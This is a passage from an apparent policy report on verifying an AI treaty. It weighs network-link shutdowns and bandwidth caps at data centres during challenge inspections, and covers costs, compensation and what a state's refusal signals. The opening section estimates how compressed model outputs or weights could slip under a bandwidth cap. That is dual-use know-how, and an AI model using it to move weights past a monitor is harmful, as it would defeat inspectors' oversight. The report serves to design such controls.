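| Ten yes-or-no replies | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 0.06 to 0.4 Mbit/s | 2 to 14 GB |

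Either of the first two compression methods would keep the site's average below the 26 Mbit/s cap for a 1 TB model without changing the wording of the answers. If the operator could shrink the model tenfold, the cap would fall to 2.6 Mbit/s, and even brief rewrites of the answers would slightly exceed it.

Only the ten-reply method would fit comfortably, and it is far from ready. Rinberg and colleagues tested it on problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve. It corrected 23% to 72% of them in easier tests and 7% to 38% in harder ones. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from the extra thinking rather than the ten bits. The large model was also given the correct answer before it replied, which would not happen in a real service.

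The lossless methods are also fragile in practice, because both ends must calculate identical predictions and small differences between chips can make the text undecodable. An operator would have to build and test the system, including the server outside the boundary, long before an inspection. The study covers only text, so it doesn't help with image or video services. Rinberg and colleagues warn that someone smuggling out proprietary information could use the same techniques to fit more of it into each bit.

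### Normal operation and the costs of a restriction

Exit monitoring under the CWC may continue throughout the inspection, but it "may not unreasonably hamper or delay the normal operation of the facility", so some disruption is allowed. The drafters were thinking of trucks queuing at a gate. A chemical plant can usually store its products for three days, but an AI service can't hold back its replies to users for that long and still operate normally.

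If an AI treaty kept the same wording, what counted as unreasonable would depend on the site. A closed training site can keep its accelerators running through an 84-hour link shutdown and send its reports afterwards, so its normal operation would suffer little. A full shutdown would stop normal operation at a site that serves chatbot users. A treaty should state which restrictions are acceptable for each type of site, because inspectors and operators would otherwise argue about them while the links were still open.

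Lost service is the most obvious drawback of a link shutdown. Companies, hospitals and public agencies may depend on a model without a substitute ready. Governments have made AI services unavailable at short notice before. In June 2026, Anthropic blocked public access to two of its models after the US government imposed export restrictions on them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). That case involved two models rather than a site's links, and it doesn't show that customers can easily bear such interruptions.

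Operators can reduce the loss by sending users to other sites. If a company has ten equal sites running at 80% of capacity and one goes offline, the other nine have to run at 89%. If the ten sites were running at 95%, the other nine would need 106% of their capacity, so some users would get slower answers or none. Rerouting requires copies of the model at the other sites. Restricting traffic at one site can't keep a model there if it already runs at the other nine, but it can still keep in an undeclared model that exists only at that site.

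Safety systems need a different solution, because fire alarms, cooling equipment and electricity controls may send readings to contractors elsewhere, and staff must be able to call an ambulance. The two sides could keep a few very slow lines open for this. A line limited to 64 kbit/s, about the rate of an ordinary digital telephone call, can carry at most 2.4 GB in 84 hours. That is too little for a large model but more than enough for an encryption key or the training code, so inspectors should know what each line is for.

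If sites training a model together wait for one another after each step, disconnecting one can stop all of them, including sites in countries that have nothing to do with the accusation. Training methods that tolerate the loss of a site, such as Google's version of DiLoCo, avoid most of this disruption. A treaty could require such methods for joint training at declared sites, but that would mean dictating engineering choices to companies that may have good reasons to use other methods.

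Rehearsals would reveal many of these problems in advance. Once a year, an operator could disconnect a declared site for a few hours with inspectors present. The operator would learn which systems failed, and the inspectors would learn how long the disconnection took and whether any unexpected signals remained. An operator that had rehearsed successfully would also find it harder to claim during a real inspection that a shutdown was impossible.

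A rival could also request an inspection to do harm, for example in the week of a product launch. MIRI's draft agreement allows up to 20 challenge inspections of a state per year. If all 20 targeted the same site and each brought an 84-hour shutdown, the site would be offline for 70 days a year. With 204-hour shutdowns, it would be offline for 170 days. A treaty would therefore need to limit the hours of restriction one site can face in a year, as well as the number of inspections.

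Time limits within each inspection would also help. A full shutdown could last a few hours, while inspectors check the links and install a limiter, and then be replaced by a cap. The restriction should end automatically unless both sides, or a neutral body, agree to extend it. But an operator that knows the end date knows exactly how long it has to wait, so inspectors must be able to seek an extension if they find a suspicious model.

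Compensation would make honest states more willing to accept the remaining losses. If an inspection idled 32,000 accelerators for 84 hours, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, the lost computing time would be worth about $5.4 million. A fund paid for by the treaty's members could cover that. Losing customers to a competitor would cost more and be much harder to price. If a neutral body found that the accusing state had acted in bad faith, that state could pay instead.

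### What a refusal would show

An inspected state might refuse any restriction on its links. The CWC's rules would allow this, but the state would still have to help clear up the concern by other means. The refusal would at least go on record, because the CWC requires the inspection report to assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received and how far this allowed them to do their work.

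A refusal should look more suspicious when fewer honest states would also refuse. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance of a violation and expect 80% of violators to refuse a particular restriction. At a large chatbot site, a full link shutdown might be so disruptive that 40% of honest states would refuse it too, so a refusal would raise the probability of a violation to only 33%. At a closed training site, perhaps 5% of honest states would refuse a cap of 26 Mbit/s, so a refusal would raise the probability to 80%. Inspectors should therefore ask for the least disruptive restriction that would work, because honest states are less likely to refuse it and a refusal is then stronger evidence of a violation.

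Even a very suspicious refusal would not show that weights had left the site or were about to, or that the site had ever held a forbidden model. A state might refuse because of hospital customers, a military tenant or a domestic court order. The inspectors could properly report only that they were unable to rule out a transfer while the links stayed open.

An operator's consent to a shutdown is weak evidence of innocence for a similar reason. An operator that copied its model abroad a month earlier loses nothing by agreeing, and may welcome the shutdown as a way to appear cooperative.

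To prevent a deadlock, a treaty could require a state that refuses one restriction to offer another from an agreed list. A state that refuses a shutdown could accept a cap. If its customers need too much bandwidth for a cap, it could allow a tap under joint custody to record the traffic. It could also hold backups and other large files in storage while continuing to send ordinary answers. A state that rejected every option, including those that would barely burden the facility's operator, would have a much weaker claim to have made every reasonable effort.
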